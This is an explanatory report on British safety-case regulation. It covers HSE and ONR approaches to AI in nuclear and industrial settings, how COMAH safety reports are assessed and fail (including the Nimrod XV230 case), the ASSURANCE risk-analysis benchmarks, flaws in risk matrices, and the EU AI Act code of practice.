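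The hardest part of the objection to answer is the possibility of a hazard that nobody identified. Random tests drawn from the expected demands will not include a demand that nobody expected. Ariane 5's software, for example, would have passed any number of tests based on Ariane 4's flights. Independent reviewers may notice the gap, but a backup of a different kind that does not share the computer's assumptions is more reliable protection.

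### HSE's position on AI in the workplace

Machine learning makes the problem harder because developers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for it. An assessor can inspect all the code that runs the model and still not know how it will classify the next image. HSE and ONR have both said how the law applies, but neither has yet set a detailed standard.

HSE considers that the 1974 Act applies to AI as it does to any other technology, so employers owe the usual duty for any risk that AI creates at work, including the risk of cyber attack. HSE hopes that as benchmarks develop, AI risk will stop being novel and employers will manage it like any other. In January 2026 HSE's board heard that inspectors are competent to judge how well employers manage AI risk.

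HSE has not published a list of acceptable uses of AI or a required level of reliability. In the 31 December 2025 version of its statement, it promised no guidance, but by July 2026 it planned to publish some during 2026/27. It has also studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites, with support from the government's AI Security Institute, and is investigating whether staff who rely on AI lose the ability to make safety decisions without it. Until the guidance appears, an operator with no accepted practice to follow has to argue from general principles, as the carbon dioxide pipeline designers did.

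### ONR's trials of AI in nuclear plant

ONR has gone further by working through real proposals. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reported that, after a 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency said there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI. A second trial ended in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and four nuclear companies drafted mock safety arguments for AI that inspects welds and handles radioactive waste.

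| Use | What the AI does | Performance | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sorts X-ray images into "cleared" and "with defects" | Target: finds 90% of serious defects, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews every image with a serious defect and samples the cleared ones |
| Waste sludge | Estimates how runny the sludge is from video of falling drops | Target: right for at least two drops in three | A qualified person decides how far to fill the container |
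| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items by sight | About 80% detection at present | A separate gamma detector checks the items picked |

Testing can support these claims because they are modest. By the same arithmetic as before, finding all of 29 serious defects shows 90% detection at 95% confidence, which is already the industry's standard for weld inspection. But real defects are scarce because manufacturers make few bad welds, so developers may need synthetic images or images from elsewhere. The weld model's developers also trained and tested it only on images of defects, so their tests cannot show how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

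A model that misses one serious defect in ten is a thousand times less reliable than ONR's cap for conventional software, so the safety case depends on the other protection, which may be weaker than it looks. A radiographer who rechecks one in ten of the images the model cleared will see only about a tenth of the defects it missed, though the sample might show that the model's performance was getting worse. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out, so something else has to catch any that the AI overlooks.

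ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position and that each use would still need its own safety case. The trial covered only models that are trained for a single task on labelled examples and do not keep learning in use. ONR noted that a person can check a suspected weld defect more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model.

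According to the report, the AI should be one layer among several in a system that fails safely. Staff need to understand what the model is for and how it fails, and must not trust it too much. The operator must monitor performance for changes in the incoming data, decide which changes require a new validation, and reassess the whole case before using the model for another job. If the AI's reliability is in doubt at the start, ONR favours stricter controls, which the operator may relax as evidence accumulates. A company that buys its AI from a contractor remains legally responsible for it.

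The mock safety cases made three claims: that the requirements were sufficiently defined, that the system met them initially, and that it would continue to meet them. The first claim is a particular problem for AI. In ONR's method for ordinary software, people check the product against a specification at every stage, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a defect looks like, which is why the developers used machine learning. ONR accepts that a risk assessment lacks a clear reference point where requirements are incomplete. Random testing carries over to AI better than the other steps, since it needs only representative cases and their correct answers.

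ONR says that good practice for AI in nuclear plant is emerging but has not yet been proved by wide use and regulatory scrutiny. It expects operators to define the evidence for each application, in proportion to the AI's role and the harm it could contribute to, and to compare the AI with the alternatives over the life of the plant. It points them to documents that may become good practice, including a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology that builds on IEC 61508, though the 2010 edition of the standard itself advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has tried the mock-case approach on AI that monitors reactors in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

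In research for ONR, the consultants Adelard recommend assessing the whole system around the AI, including the people, data and organisation, because nobody can understand the risk by analysing the algorithm alone. ONR reports their finding that research has not yet identified a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR sees signs that a suitable design of the surrounding system may be enough in some applications. For now, that means an operator can use AI near a serious hazard if something else, whose reliability the operator can demonstrate, would prevent the accident when the AI is wrong.

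## How assessors judge a demonstration and how it fails

A regulator must decide whether an operator's demonstration is convincing. The procedure is easiest to follow for COMAH sites, because HSE publishes much of the guidance it gives its assessors. According to the *Review of enforcement in chemicals industry* by BIS, then the government's business department, a new upper-tier site must submit its safety report before it starts operating. The operator must then review and revise the report every five years, or sooner if necessary.

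### Who assesses a safety report

An assessment manager runs the team that examines the report. The team works from the competent authority's Safety Report Assessment Manual. The 2015 edition, which HSE publishes under its *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*, has separate criteria for nine subjects: the description of the site, the prediction of accidents, the prevention policy and management system, mechanical engineering, electrical and control systems, process safety, human factors, the environment, and emergency response. No single inspector is likely to be expert in all nine.

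Before reading a report, each assessor should know what the manager expects and how much the site can fairly be asked to provide. HSE (2020) bases the second point, in a guide to assessing chemical warehouses, on its rule that the depth of analysis should be proportionate.

HSE's *Technical Assessment Criteria* sets out two technical criteria that apply to every site. The operator should clearly link its measures to the major accidents it has described, and show how those measures will prevent foreseeable failures. Describing an excellent sprinkler system does not meet the first criterion if the site's worst accident would be a cloud of chlorine. Assessors apply the second criterion separately to design, construction, operation, maintenance and modification, because a sound design can still fail through poor maintenance or a careless alteration.

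HSE's policy for major hazards requires the whole team to judge whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate. This makes it harder for one specialist to insist on a favourite device, or for an operator to persuade one inspector to drop a useful measure.

### Sampling the evidence

Assessors cannot check every document at a large chemical works, so the manual commits them to a consistent, proportionate, targeted and transparent approach that relies on prima facie evidence. HSE's *COMAH Safety reports* defines this as evidence that supports a demonstration as long as nothing contradicts it.

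For electrical and control systems, HSE wants samples of the documents that a well-run plant produces anyway. An assessor might ask for a study of the short-circuit currents that could occur at one typical switchboard, a record of who may operate the high-voltage equipment, and inspection records for electrical equipment in areas where gas could ignite. If the plant has to write these specially, the assessor has reason to suspect that documents outside the sample are missing too.

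An assessor who relies on prima facie evidence will accept a false maintenance record if nothing in the report contradicts it, and an operator that chooses its own samples will send the best ones. Most of the evidence that could contradict the report is at the site.

### Checking the report against the site

Each COMAH site has an intervention manager, an inspector who coordinates the COMAH Competent Authority's dealings with the operator. According to the authority's *Performance Recognition Framework* (2022), inspectors use evidence of how well an operator controls its major hazards to decide how much to inspect and which questions to ask. They can then spend less time reading documents in the site office and more time checking the plant.

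This rewards operators that collect good evidence, but it also lets an operator steer inspectors towards what it does well. The authority asks operators to check with the intervention manager that their evidence is directly relevant to the planned inspection. An inspector who wants an independent view can still pick a valve from the drawings, find it on the plant, ask for its last test record and ask the person on shift what it does.

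Practice can differ from a written risk assessment in very simple ways. In July 2006 Dreamspace, an inflatable artwork 50 metres square that people could walk through, lifted in the wind in a public park, killing two people and injuring 27. Russ (2010), in *Risk Assessment in the UK Health and Safety System*, reported that the designer's risk assessment called for 40 tethers but the company that put up the structure had used 22, a fault that anyone who had read the assessment could have found by counting.

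An advisory group had looked at the event beforehand but concentrated on matters such as crowd control. It had no structural engineers and did not ask for wind load calculations. HSE successfully prosecuted the designer, the company and the park authority. Including the right specialists would probably have helped more than a longer document.

Inspectors are less likely to find a hazard that nobody has written down. In May 2004 an explosion at the ICL Plastics factory in Glasgow killed nine workers and injured 33. Gas had leaked from a corroded underground pipe and collected in the basement. Russ, who worked at HSE's laboratory in Buxton, noted that the installers had met the standard of 1969, but that the company had never maintained the buried pipe or identified corrosion as a hazard. An inspector checking the risk assessment against the factory would have found no entry on corrosion to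 check, but starting with a plan of the gas supply would have given them a reason to ask about the pipe.

### Disagreements and poor cases

HSE expects to settle the vast majority of decisions fairly quickly after the assessment. Inspectors discuss any further measure that looks reasonable with the operator and agree what to do about it, taking what HSE calls a "firm but fair" line. An operator that disagrees can ask for clarification and then use a challenge procedure that the authority and industry developed together. It can still appeal against a formal notice to an employment tribunal.

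When a report is poor, the assessors can ask for more information. In Ireland, which implements the same European directive, the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) allows an inspector to accept a report, ask for further information, or reject a seriously deficient report and require a new one.

British inspectors can also serve improvement and prohibition notices when the plant itself falls short. Under the COMAH regulations, the authority must stop a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. HSE has a stronger position offshore, where an operator cannot run an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case.

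### Recurring faults and their signs

The Health and Safety Laboratory, then HSE's research arm, searched the literature and HSE's own experience for common mistakes. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* presents the results with 26 case studies. Russ reproduces a list of 19 pitfalls, several of which are ways for a company to reach the answer it wants.

A demonstration can fail because it considers too few further measures, or none. A short list is easy to spot, but a longer one can be rigged. An operator that does not want gas detectors can compare doing nothing with rebuilding the whole plant, then reject the rebuilding as too expensive. It can also combine a cheap, useful detector with an expensive wall and reject the pair. A list with no partial or moderately priced measures is a sign of rigging. The assessor can test the list by naming an obvious missing option and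 asking what it would cost.

An operator can also split up the benefits of a measure until none of them seems worth the cost. Suppose a fire pump would cost £200,000 and reduce the harm from five different accidents, with a benefit of £15,000 for each. With a proportion factor of 10, the operator could justify spending £150,000 on any one accident, so it rejects the pump five times. The combined benefit is £75,000, which justifies spending up to £750,000. The operator makes the same mistake if it assesses a sensor and the valve it controls as separate projects, since neither achieves anything alone. In both cases the sign is that the same cost appears in full in several calculations and the benefits are never added together.

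The laboratory also found companies citing inappropriate good practice, such as an approach borrowed from an industry with different hazards. Such a demonstration doesn't explain how well each standard fits the site, though its list of respected standards may make it look well referenced. An assessor should be particularly suspicious if a standard is older than the last major change to the plant.

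Some operators use cost-benefit analysis to justify removing an existing safeguard. Suppose a standby cooling pump costs £40,000 a year to maintain and the estimated safety benefit is £3,000 a year. The cost is about 13 times the benefit, so the operator argues that keeping the pump is grossly disproportionate. This argument is weaker than the same argument against buying the pump would have been, although an economist might treat the two alike. The low estimate of risk may come from a good record that the pump helped to produce. The operator has also already shown that it can afford and run the pump, and many errors in the estimate would now lead to a more dangerous plant.

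HSE accepts that operators may relax controls only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, or when far fewer people are at risk. An operator that wants to move money from an existing control to a better one can argue that the replacement protects people at least as well. A calculation that starts from the money saved, with no new fact about the hazard, is a sign of a faulty argument for relaxing controls.

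The first pitfall on the laboratory's list is carrying out a risk assessment to justify a decision the company has already made. Dates often reveal this, for example when the comparison of options is dated after the purchase order. Assumptions often reveal it too. If every uncertain figure favours the chosen design, the author probably knew the answer in advance. The records of a real comparison usually include an option that looked promising and failed, or a preferred design that had to be changed.

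Other pitfalls come more from carelessness or poor organisation.

| Pitfall | What an assessor might notice |
|---|---|
| Using a generic assessment for a particular site | The text would suit any other site equally well |
| Considering the risk from only one activity | No accident starts in one unit and spreads to another |
| Dividing the assessment between several people | Nobody covers the points where one team hands over to the next |
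| Leaving out employees who know the work | The written procedure differs from what the night shift does |
| Choosing an unrepresentative sample of accidents | The largest possible accident is missing from the sample |
| Failing to act on the results | Recommended actions have no owner or are long overdue |

To address gaps between teams, Russ recommends that each team assess its own work and then send a representative to a joint assessment of the whole process. She also wants someone who does not work in the area to take part, because people who know a place well stop seeing its risks.

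### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe. Russ attributes the fire to fuel that leaked from a coupling, while the RAF's board of inquiry thought fuel might also have overflowed from a tank. HSE does not investigate air accidents, so the Ministry of Defence asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review the loss. He reported in October 2009.

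The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years. Its original design included a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Engineers later extended the hot-air system to supply an extra cooling pack and added in-flight refuelling equipment. Some of the hot pipework passed through a space where escaping fuel could collect. According to Russ, nobody properly assessed the risk when the aircraft was modified, and nobody acted on maintenance records showing earlier fuel leaks. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but the fleet kept flying with the same arrangement.

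By then the Ministry's Nimrod project team had already commissioned a safety case. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, analysed the hazards in two phases. This was the best chance to find the fault, because people had to go through the aircraft system by system and ask what could cause a fire. They did list the danger from the hot duct, as hazard H73.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. He also found that when its staff handed the work over, they did not tell the customer how much remained unfinished. The technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

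The project team could have discovered all this by reading the reports. Manton and Eccles, in *A simple end-to-end guide to COMAH report writing and Management*, quote the review's finding that the team did not read them carefully or follow its own safety plan, and left the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. The team also failed to properly involve the people who operated the aircraft.

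The team then classified H73, one of the unresolved hazards, as "Tolerable", although a fire there could destroy the aircraft. This allowed it to treat the aircraft's risks as ALARP without changing the duct or the refuelling equipment. Nobody had shown that a further measure would cost too much, because the team never considered what more it could do. The work was nominally finished in 2005, and XV230 caught fire the following year.

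Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If 40 aircraft had each flown for 30 years without one being lost to fire, the 1,200 aircraft-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 400 a year for each aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 40 would lose an aircraft every ten years on average. The years before engineers fitted the refuelling equipment also gave little evidence about the danger of using it.

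The Nimrod case shows several of the pitfalls the laboratory identified, including ineffective use of consultants and failure to act on the results. An outside assessor could have chosen one catastrophic hazard and asked for the evidence that closed it. The case would probably have failed this simple test, because there was no adequate evidence for hazard H73.

### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove that a system was safe. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also recommended a new, independent military airworthiness regulator, and the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The Ministry did not adopt the name "Risk Case", and its aircraft still have safety cases.

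The "home-grown" principle addresses the Nimrod failure most directly. A company can hire consultants to model an explosion, but if the consultants also make the judgements, nobody inside the company may understand the argument well enough to notice that it is incomplete. Haddon-Cave described the project team as having "outsourced its thinking". The other principles make the case easier to read for the people who run the system, which helps only if somebody expects them to read it and lets them object.

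### The complaint that safety cases are too long

The Fingleton taskforce made a related complaint about nuclear power in 2025. It wanted safety cases to serve the operators again, and blamed their present form on a system that puts process before results. In its view, regulators and companies use complex procedures to protect themselves because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. They can then excuse a poor outcome by saying they followed the process. The taskforce also blamed weak competition, which gives companies little reason to challenge expensive demands, and overlapping regulators, with as many as six on a single defence project.

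Manton and Eccles had described the same problem at chemical sites. A COMAH report for a simple terminal with a few tanks could reach 400 pages, and one for a refinery could fill many volumes. They thought only the most dedicated reader could understand such reports, although senior managers and front-line operators most needed to. Their consultancy helps companies write these reports and sells software for doing so, which gives them a commercial interest in the problem as well as direct experience of it.

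Reports are long partly because a plant can have many potential major accidents. Manton and Eccles expected a simple unit to have about 50 and a refinery up to 1,000, of which the operator would study about 100 in detail. At three pages each, those 100 would take 300 pages. The authority's own guidance also added length, because operators used its 109-page manual on how to judge a report as instructions for writing one. Manton and Eccles recommended dividing the report into a short section for the whole site and one for each unit. The unit's manager would be responsible for its section, and a process engineer would keep it up to date.

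HSE says it requires a summary, links to recognised standards and the company's own management systems, and samples of evidence, which is less than a 400-page report suggests. ONR has told operators that the people who use a safety case should be able to understand it. Otherwise, regulators have relied on the new principles and policy on good practice to cut repeated work.

These answers probably will not shorten many documents by themselves. Adding a page takes a company little effort and may prevent a question from an inspector, while leaving one out could cause months of delay. The company may also need the record to meet its burden of proof in court. To address delay and conflicting demands, the taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would hear regulators, industry and others in public and make the final decision on major projects. A single decision-maker could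 reduce duplication between regulators, but operators would still have the same legal reason to keep a full record.

It is harder to judge how much this costs. The taskforce did not publish supporting evidence for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, so outsiders cannot check them. Its example of air filters for a Japanese-designed reactor concerns an unnecessary control, not an overlong document. The taskforce also acknowledged that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record and that most of the organisations it consulted trusted the regulators. The safety record does not show that long safety cases made the industry safe, but it does mean reformers must show which parts of them operators can do without.

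The Nimrod safety case complicates the taskforce's explanation. It became a paper exercise even though no outside regulator demanded it, since the Ministry of Defence regulated the airworthiness of its own aircraft. An operator may therefore fail to use a safety case even when it is written for the operator's own use. A short case that sets out the main hazards, the reasons for rejecting each measure and where to find the evidence would address both complaints, provided that someone with no stake in the result checks some of the references against the evidence itself.

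## Whether numbers would make the judgment better

The Fingleton taskforce's call for more cost-benefit analysis makes sense only if the calculations are reliable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested their reliability by having several teams of specialists assess the same chemical site and comparing the results.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams assessed the same plant, an ammonia store according to CORDIS, the Commission's research database. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou wrote in *ASSURANCE* (2000) that the results differed very widely but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore ran a second exercise, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues reported its results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis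 of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

Seven teams took part, including HSE's own major-hazards assessors. They had the same documents, visited the site once and could question its staff. The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller vessels. The organisers concealed its identity by putting it on an invented map beside a town, a stadium and a holiday resort. Each team first looked for possible accidents in its own way, and then all analysed 11 agreed ones.

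Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong first. The table shows how far the calculated results differed. The two frequencies are the teams' revised figures, produced after they agreed some basic facts about the plant.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a lorry's loading arm breaking or coming loose | 1 in 6.7 million a year | 1 in 480 a year | 14,000 |
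| Frequency of a 10-inch pipe rupturing | 1 in 1.3 million a year | 1 in 220,000 a year | 6 |
| Distance at which a burst pressurised vessel could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average distance at which individual risk falls to 1 in 100,000 a year | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Deaths in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

Before the revision, the estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, and some had ignored that parts of the plant were not always in use. An operator analysing its own plant would know the pipe's length and when each part was in use, so this part of the disagreement is weak evidence against QRA.

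Other causes of disagreement are harder to remove. The teams used different databases of failure rates, took different figures from the same database, and included different causes of failure. For the lorry's loading arm, five teams' estimates were within a factor of 40 of each other. The sixth team divided the accident into four causes, such as the lorry moving off too soon. Data existed for only one of these, so the analysts guessed the other three. Dividing an accident into its causes usually makes an analysis more informative, but here it made the total depend mostly on guesses.

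Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that agreeing on the facts had generally reduced the spread of estimates to between ten and a hundredfold, except for the loading arm. But in their own figures, the estimates for three other accidents still differed by factors of about 250, 600 and 3,000.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread if a ship's tank burst ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much would evaporate and how much would dissolve in the water. Starting with consequences, as HSE's screening method did, avoids the problem of unknown frequencies, but experts' estimates of the consequences can still differ by a large factor.

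The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them put a burst lorry tank among the least likely. The seventh team put it among the most likely, because only one or two things had to go wrong. That team also classed a break in the ship's loading arm as highly improbable, although four of the other teams thought it the most likely accident. Lauridsen and colleagues blamed the seventh team's method, which counted barriers without accounting for how strong each one was. A qualitative argument that relies on the number of safeguards has the same weakness.

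Agreement between the six teams does not show that they were right, because nobody knows the true frequencies and analysts who use the same databases may make the same errors. Lauridsen and colleagues also cited an earlier exercise on the reliability of systems, in which each team's error range for its own result was much narrower than the spread between teams. An operator that commissions one QRA will therefore tend to be too confident in it, even if the report includes an estimate of its uncertainty.

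### Ten reviewers and one risk analysis

The Centre's third exercise was closer to the assessment of a safety report. Ten reviewers, mostly from central and eastern Europe, acted as inspectors and judged an existing analysis of a food-processing plant that used sulphur dioxide and stored ethanol (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*).

Most reviewers accepted the operator's list of possible accidents. They disagreed about frequencies, especially for accidents caused by human error, and about the formulas that convert a dose of gas or heat into a chance of death. When the organisers put each reviewer's preferred figures into the same computer program, the calculated risks differed considerably. Opinions varied at least as much as in the earlier exercises, although this time everybody started from the same analysis.

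The consultant who had supplied the original frequencies objected that some of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and probably had no data behind them. The reviewers also paid little attention to the assumption that staff would take 20 minutes to stop a leak. A later check showed that the result was more sensitive to this assumption than to the others.

Fabbri and colleagues studied ten people and one plant, and did not claim statistical significance. They did not ask the reviewers whether any further measure was reasonably practicable, so the study is only indirect evidence about how far inspectors agree on ALARP. It does suggest that inspectors who had to estimate the risk themselves would often disagree. In its COMAH guidance, HSE expected differences of opinion within an assessment team and wanted managers to resolve them. Resolving them produces a single decision, but does not show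 whether another team would have reached the same one.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Operators often use a risk matrix when they cannot calculate a frequency. The sulphur dioxide plant's operator scored each accident from 1 to 4 for severity and for likelihood, then multiplied the two scores. The rupture of a rail tank wagon would release 54 tonnes of the gas and could kill many people outside the site. The operator gave it 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood. A leak that staff could not shut off might severely injure someone on site. The operator gave it 2 for each, so both accidents had a total score of 4.

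A matrix can also put accidents in the wrong order. Suppose an operator uses this one:

| Frequency | 1 to 10 deaths | 11 to 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 a year | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000 a year or less | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates a tank rupture that would kill 90 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,100 a year as "medium". It rates a hose failure that would kill 11 people and has a frequency of 1 in 900 a year as "high". On average, the tank rupture would cause one death every 12 years and the hose failure one every 82 years. An operator that followed the matrix would deal first with the hose failure, which would cause about a seventh as many deaths on average.

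The risk analyst Anthony Cox examined such errors in 2008 and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his most damaging result. When severe accidents are rare and minor ones common, as is often the case, a matrix can put accidents in the wrong order more often than tossing a coin would.

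*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reported that a growing number of scientists, engineers and managers support Cox's criticism. It also noted that people recommend matrices most strongly when they have little or no data. A matrix then makes a guess look like a result, because nobody can check whether an accident is in the right band.

These faults do not affect every qualitative demonstration. An operator does not need to rank its accidents if it compares its controls with good practice and then considers each further measure separately. A matrix can also help to choose which accidents to study first, if the operator allows for errors near the category boundaries. The serious mistake is to stop looking for measures because a risk falls in the matrix's "medium" band.

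### The academic criticisms of ALARP

Robert Melchers, a structural engineer, argued in 2001 that ALARP was vague and hard to contest. The wording is vague because nobody can measure "reasonably". People living beside a plant can compare a published risk with a published limit, but they will find it much harder to challenge an inspector's opinion that enough has been done.

Defenders can reply that an operator must list the measures it rejected and explain why, which gives a critic something specific to dispute. A risk calculation is not necessarily easier to dispute, since the ASSURANCE specialists needed separate case studies to find out why their results differed. Melchers's criticism is strongest where the reasons are unpublished, and publishing them would answer it better than adding a calculation.

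In 2011, the economist Michael Jones-Lee, who worked on the British value of preventing a fatality, and the risk analyst Terje Aven questioned the economic basis of gross disproportion. The objection is that the official value already reflects what people would pay for safety, so multiplying it by a proportion factor counts their preference twice. With a value of £2 million and a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £20 million to prevent one death. The same money could prevent ten deaths where each costs £2 million to prevent.

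HSE's position rests on case law rather than economics, but there are also practical replies to Jones-Lee and Aven's objection. Money that a chemical company saves on a blast wall will probably not go to road safety, and the company's neighbours bear a risk from which the company profits. Giving extra weight to safety also allows for poor estimates of risk, but this reason is much weaker for common accidents with good records. The objection is therefore most persuasive where the risk is well measured.

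Ben Ale, a Dutch risk specialist, and his colleagues argued in 2015 that cost-benefit analysis fails for rare catastrophes, because multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability gives a small expected benefit. An accident that would kill 1,000 people, with a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year, has an expected cost of about £226 a year at the official value of preventing a death. Even if spending 10 times the expected benefit were considered reasonable, the calculation would justify only £2,260 a year to prevent the accident.

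HSE partly accepts this by restricting how operators may use cost-benefit analysis. Its principles for such analysis also count the cost of evacuations, food bans and abandoned land as harm that a measure would avoid, which can add a great deal for a nuclear accident. But these rules do not help when the probability is unreliable. Suppose a device would prevent the loading-arm accident for 20 years, and the accident would kill five people. With a proportion factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to about £340 if the lowest ASSURANCE estimate of the probability were used and £4.8 million if the highest were used, a difference too large for any plausible factor to compensate for.

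### Numerical limits in the Netherlands

The Netherlands set numerical limits on risks to the public. The table compares the Dutch limits that Lauridsen and colleagues reported in 2002 with the levels above which HSE considers a risk intolerable.

| Risk to the public | Dutch limit in 2002 | HSE's intolerable level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual, new site | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
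| Death of an individual, existing site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| An accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The limit on large accidents was 1 in 1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people had to be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch also required risks to be "as low as reasonably achievable", so on paper, meeting the limit was not enough. The Netherlands has since replaced the legislation, and its Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024, so the current rules may differ.

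The Dutch limits look much stricter than HSE's, but the two countries use numbers differently. A British operator well inside the limit must still adopt every reasonably practicable measure. A Dutch planner could use the limit to decide directly whether someone may build a house near a plant, which is quicker and easier to explain to the landowner.

Using numbers to make the judgment works only if different analysts would reach the same decision. In ASSURANCE, five teams calculated the distance at which individual risk fell to 1 in a million a year, and their comparable results ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. A house 1,200 metres away would have been allowed under three of the results and forbidden under two.

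A system of fixed limits therefore needs standard data and methods. The Dutch published a QRA manual, known as the Purple Book, in 1999. The European Working Group on Land-Use Planning's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks* supplies common accident scenarios for six types of dangerous substance. Eight teams from public authorities tried out the scenarios on two fictitious sites.

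Standard methods make results consistent, which is fair to companies and their neighbours, but they do not make them accurate. If the manual gives one failure rate for all pipes of a certain kind, a badly maintained pipe has the same calculated risk as a well-maintained one, so the authorities must inspect maintenance separately. A manual also cannot supply a failure rate for a technology that nobody has used.

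The British system can deal with such a technology, but it depends more on operators looking hard for further measures, and on inspectors having the expertise to notice what is missing and the authority to insist on it. It also needs some way to check that inspectors treat similar sites alike, which is difficult when they don't express their conclusions in a common unit.

### What calculation adds and what it leaves out

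Numbers allow an operator to add risks together. Suppose that 40 different accidents at a site each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing the same neighbour. Each risk is within HSE's tolerable region, and the operator might have a sound reason for leaving the controls as they are. Together they expose the neighbour to a risk of 1 in 2,500 a year, which is intolerable, but someone who judged the accidents one at a time would probably not notice.

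Numbers also put unlike risks in the same unit. An operator deciding whether to spend £1 million on preventing a fire or a toxic release can compare how many deaths each option would prevent. Words such as "unlikely" would not help with that comparison, and the ASSURANCE teams disagreed about what "likely" and "catastrophic" meant.

A rough calculation can be enough if the answer is far from the limit. The ASSURANCE teams' societal risk figures differed by a factor of up to 100, but all were above the Dutch limit because the organisers had deliberately put a dense population near the plant. HSE advises operators to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis, especially when using it to reject a measure. If plausible changes to the assumptions change the conclusion, the calculation does not justify the rejection.

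Deciding what goes into the calculation still takes judgement. Somebody has to notice that a corroded caisson could fall on a pipeline, that a written procedure differs from what the night shift does, or that a failure rate comes from a different kind of plant. An engineer can also act on judgement before there are any data, for example by fitting an interlock because drivers can forget to disconnect a hose.

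The reviewers in the third exercise thought that the final figure might not be the most valuable product of a QRA, because the analysis also shows which parts of a plant are critical. An operator can get some of that benefit without calculating a total, by working out how an accident would develop and what would have to fail. But an operator that claims the total risk is tolerable needs at least a defensible upper limit on the frequency of each accident, including accidents for which it has no data.

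## What AI laws and company policies ask for by comparison

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are in the position of an operator with no accident data. HSE considers the 1974 Act to cover risks from AI at work already, but none of the main rules written specifically for frontier models includes the ALARP duty, and most rely on thresholds.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, such as HSE's limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a beginner enough help to make a biological weapon. A developer can test for a capability without estimating how often anyone would misuse it, so nearly all the rules use capability thresholds. The rules differ in who sets the threshold, who checks it, and what happens when a model reaches it.

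### The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify how far they must reduce the risks.

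The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for AI developers in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, assessing whether the model meets them, and using the result to decide whether to proceed. They also commit to safety measures that keep the risk acceptable throughout the model's life.

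Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer sets the risk criteria and applies them, though it must justify both to the Commission's AI Office. The criteria are normally tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer may add risk estimates to the tiers. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected.

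The code requires an estimate of both probability and severity, but the estimate can be qualitative. A developer can use a word such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. This is close to British practice and has the same weaknesses.

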